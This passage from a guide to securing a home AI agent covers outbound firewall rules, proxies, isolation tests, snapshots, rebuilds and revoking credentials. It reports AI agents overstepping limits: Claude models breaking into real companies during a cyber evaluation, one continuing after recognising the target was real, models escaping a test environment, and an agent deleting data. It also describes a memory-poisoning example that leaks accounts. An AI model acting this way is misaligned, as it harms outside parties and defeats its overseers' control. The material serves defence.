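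IMDA prefers a proxy to a plain firewall list. The NCSC starts with lists and suggests proxies where lists don't give enough control, with a person approving any communication outside the agreed limits. NVIDIA accepts lists enforced through a proxy or by address or port. For a home with a handful of permitted services, a firewall list is probably enough. A company whose agents browse widely has more reason to run a proxy.

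A proxy can also keep credentials off the device, which the NCSC, IMDA and NVIDIA all favour in some form. In IMDA's version, the agent sends a request with a placeholder instead of the real token. The proxy takes the token from a secure store, inserts it and forwards the request. An attacker who copies every file from the Pi gets a placeholder that is useless elsewhere. This protects the token from theft far better than from misuse, because the agent can still make any request that the proxy permits.

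Data can still leave the device under strict outbound rules. Anything the agent reads may go to the model provider as part of the prompt, and the agent can send a document to the wrong person through a permitted chat or file-sharing service. The rules only limit where data can go, so the owner still has to decide what data the agent gets.

### Testing the rules

A firewall may not enforce the rules on its settings page, because other system settings can prevent a policy from taking effect. IMDA therefore recommends negative tests, in which someone attempts the forbidden actions and confirms that they fail.

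To test this layout, the owner can log in to the Pi and try to open the printer's page, the storage drive, the router's settings and a website that isn't on the list. All four attempts should fail. The model provider and the update servers should still respond, because the four attempts would also fail on a Pi with no working connection. The owner should then try to reach the control panel from a phone with Wi-Fi switched off.

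Typing these commands is better than asking the agent whether it can reach the printer, because the model may answer without trying. IMDA also suggests giving the agent realistic tasks that require something forbidden, to see whether it looks for a way around the restriction. Both tests are worth repeating after a router update or a change to the rules.

The human safeguards also need testing. IMDA suggests asking OpenClaw to "clean up the folder" and checking that it shows a preview and waits for approval before deleting anything. IMDA also recommends repeating this test within a long job. Summer Yue's agent had worked well on a small inbox for weeks before it lost her instruction in a large one.

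### Test machines that were online after all

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what can happen when nobody checks the isolation. Anthropic had been testing Claude's hacking skills in simulated networks run by Irregular, an outside company. In each exercise, Claude had to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompt, everything was a simulation and Claude had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

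Claude searched for its targets, found real systems and broke into those of three organisations. In four runs, it attacked a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In another run, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, including one at a security company. In the last, it broke into a company's internet-facing application.

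The earliest incident dates from April. Anthropic found all of them within a day of starting a review on 23 July, which suggests that they weren't hard to spot once someone looked. The two organisations it had reached by the end of the month hadn't noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and accessed the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic was the second major AI lab to disclose such an incident that month (Fortune, 2026).

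Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and six of them led to a break-in, about one in 23,500. An owner can't use that figure to estimate the risk at home, because the model was told to attack something in these exercises and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it normally applies to released models.

The cause matters more to an owner than the rate. Two specialist companies both believed the machines were offline, but a simple connection test could have shown otherwise. Anthropic says carefully checking every internet path beforehand, or monitoring the logs live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

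The false statement in the prompt probably made things worse by giving Claude a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real but continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped when it realised that the target was real. Anthropic says the newest model's response may be a sign of progress, but acknowledges that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

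Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Nobody disputes that the open connection was a human error, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in this interpretation, and Opus 4.7's behaviour fits it poorly. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, was in talks to review the transcripts when Anthropic published its account.

The tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data, and Anthropic reported no damage to either, but outsiders were harmed. A dedicated device at home has the same limitation. It can protect its owner's files while the agent attacks a stranger's server, so the layout relies on outbound rules to protect other people.

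### Undoing a failed command

Some researchers try to make harmful commands reversible. Yan built a wrapper that sorts each of an agent's commands into one of three groups. It runs harmless ones, such as listing a folder, and blocks known destructive ones. Before running anything else, it copies the working folder. If the command fails, the wrapper restores the copy, and if it succeeds, the wrapper throws the copy away. With $S_t$ for the files before command $C$ and $\Delta_C$ for the changes the command makes, the rule is

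$$S_{t+1}=\begin{cases}S_t+\Delta_C & \text{if } C \text{ succeeds}\\ S_t & \text{if } C \text{ fails.}\end{cases}$$

This is useful when an installation stops halfway and leaves a project broken. It doesn't help when a mistaken command succeeds. If the agent deletes the wrong folder and the blocklist doesn't catch the command, the operating system reports success and the wrapper discards the only copy.

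Yan tested the wrapper on ten scenarios, with 80 attempts. It handled all 20 attempts correctly in each of four categories: harmless commands, destructive commands, failed changes and valid changes. Even 20 independent successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14% at the 95% confidence level, and these attempts weren't independent, because they repeated the same few scenarios. The result for destructive commands covers only commands already on the blocklist.

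The language model in the test had about 26 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Large models have thousands of times as many, so we can learn little from the test about how a capable agent would respond to a refusal, including whether it would look for a way around it. Yan observed that small models sometimes just repeated the refused command.

Yan's reported overhead of 14.5% is also wrong, or at least unexplained. Installing a software package took 4.69 seconds without the wrapper and 6.51 seconds with it, about 39% longer. Most of the extra 1.8 seconds was spent copying a 250-megabyte folder. At the same speed, copying a 25-gigabyte folder would take about three minutes before every such command.

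A file system that supports snapshots can avoid most of that delay. It records the state of the disk at one moment and afterwards stores only what changes. Yan's storage supported snapshots, but the prototype didn't use them. An owner can take a snapshot every hour and keep each one for a week, whether or not the agent's commands succeeded. The owner could then recover from a command that ran without error but was a mistake. An agent with root access can delete snapshots on its own disk, so the owner should regularly copy them to another machine.

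Yan acknowledges that a snapshot can't unsend an email or any other request to an outside service. For these, Yan proposes taking a reverse action where one exists, such as shutting down a cloud server the agent had just started. There was no such action for the volume that PocketOS's agent deleted.

### Rebuilding on a schedule

A snapshot also preserves any problems the device had before the owner took the snapshot. Rebuilding instead starts from a clean copy of the operating system made before the agent ran. For a Raspberry Pi, the owner can keep this copy on a second memory card.

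NVIDIA recommends destroying and recreating an agent's environment periodically, for example weekly for virtual machines, mainly because old credentials and code from finished projects build up and make a later break-in more rewarding. IMDA puts more emphasis on rebuilding after a compromise or strange behaviour. Scheduled rebuilds don't depend on anyone noticing a problem first. If an intruder gets in at a random moment, a weekly rebuild removes them after three and a half days on average and seven at most, provided nothing they changed comes back with the restored files.

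The owner will want to keep the agent's memory, since months of notes make a personal assistant useful, but it may contain an attacker's instructions. In an example from IMDA, the agent remembers one rule to gather all the data for a financial report in one place, and another to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each rule looks sensible alone, but together they leak the accounts. An owner who restores the memory folder without reading it would restore both rules.

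It is safer to copy back documents and read through the saved instructions, leaving out anything unfamiliar. Skills should come from their original sources, not from the old disk. The owner can then install updates, issue new credentials and rerun the firewall tests. Someone who has done this a few times can probably finish in under an hour, which matters because people tend to skip long chores.

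### Stopping the agent and revoking its credentials

In an emergency, stopping the agent's program may not be enough. According to Turner, the NCSC says organisations should be able to "pull the plug" immediately, which may also mean restricting network access and cutting the connection to the language model. At home, switching off the Pi does all of this at once. It also erases whatever was in the Pi's memory, so a company that wants to investigate may prefer to disconnect the machine from the network first and leave it running.

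Neither action affects a token that someone has already copied. The owner has to revoke it at the service that issued it, from a different computer. This is much quicker if the owner has already listed every credential on the device, including the agent's key for its model provider, along with the page where each can be cancelled.

IMDA recommends replacing credentials regularly, and immediately after strange behaviour, the discovery of a malicious skill or the disclosure of a vulnerability. OpenClaw publishes security advisories so often that replacing credentials after every one is unworkable. An owner can reasonably install updates promptly and replace credentials only when a flaw could have exposed them. Credentials that expire within hours reduce the work, and both the NCSC and NVIDIA recommend short lifetimes.

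The owner also has to look for what the agent left elsewhere. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, lists newly authorised apps, published software packages, changes to code repositories and notes left for other agents. It also recommends relying on logs from the services the agent used, since the agent doesn't write those.

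Such logs may be deleted too soon. The same article mentions a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the police in Philadelphia, which went undetected for 72 days. It also mentions a breach in Australia that OpenAI reported to the Australian authorities after 84 days. An organisation that deletes logs after 90 days, as many do, would have had 18 days left to investigate the first incident and 6 to investigate the second. The log computer in the household layout can easily keep a year of logs, because text takes up little space.
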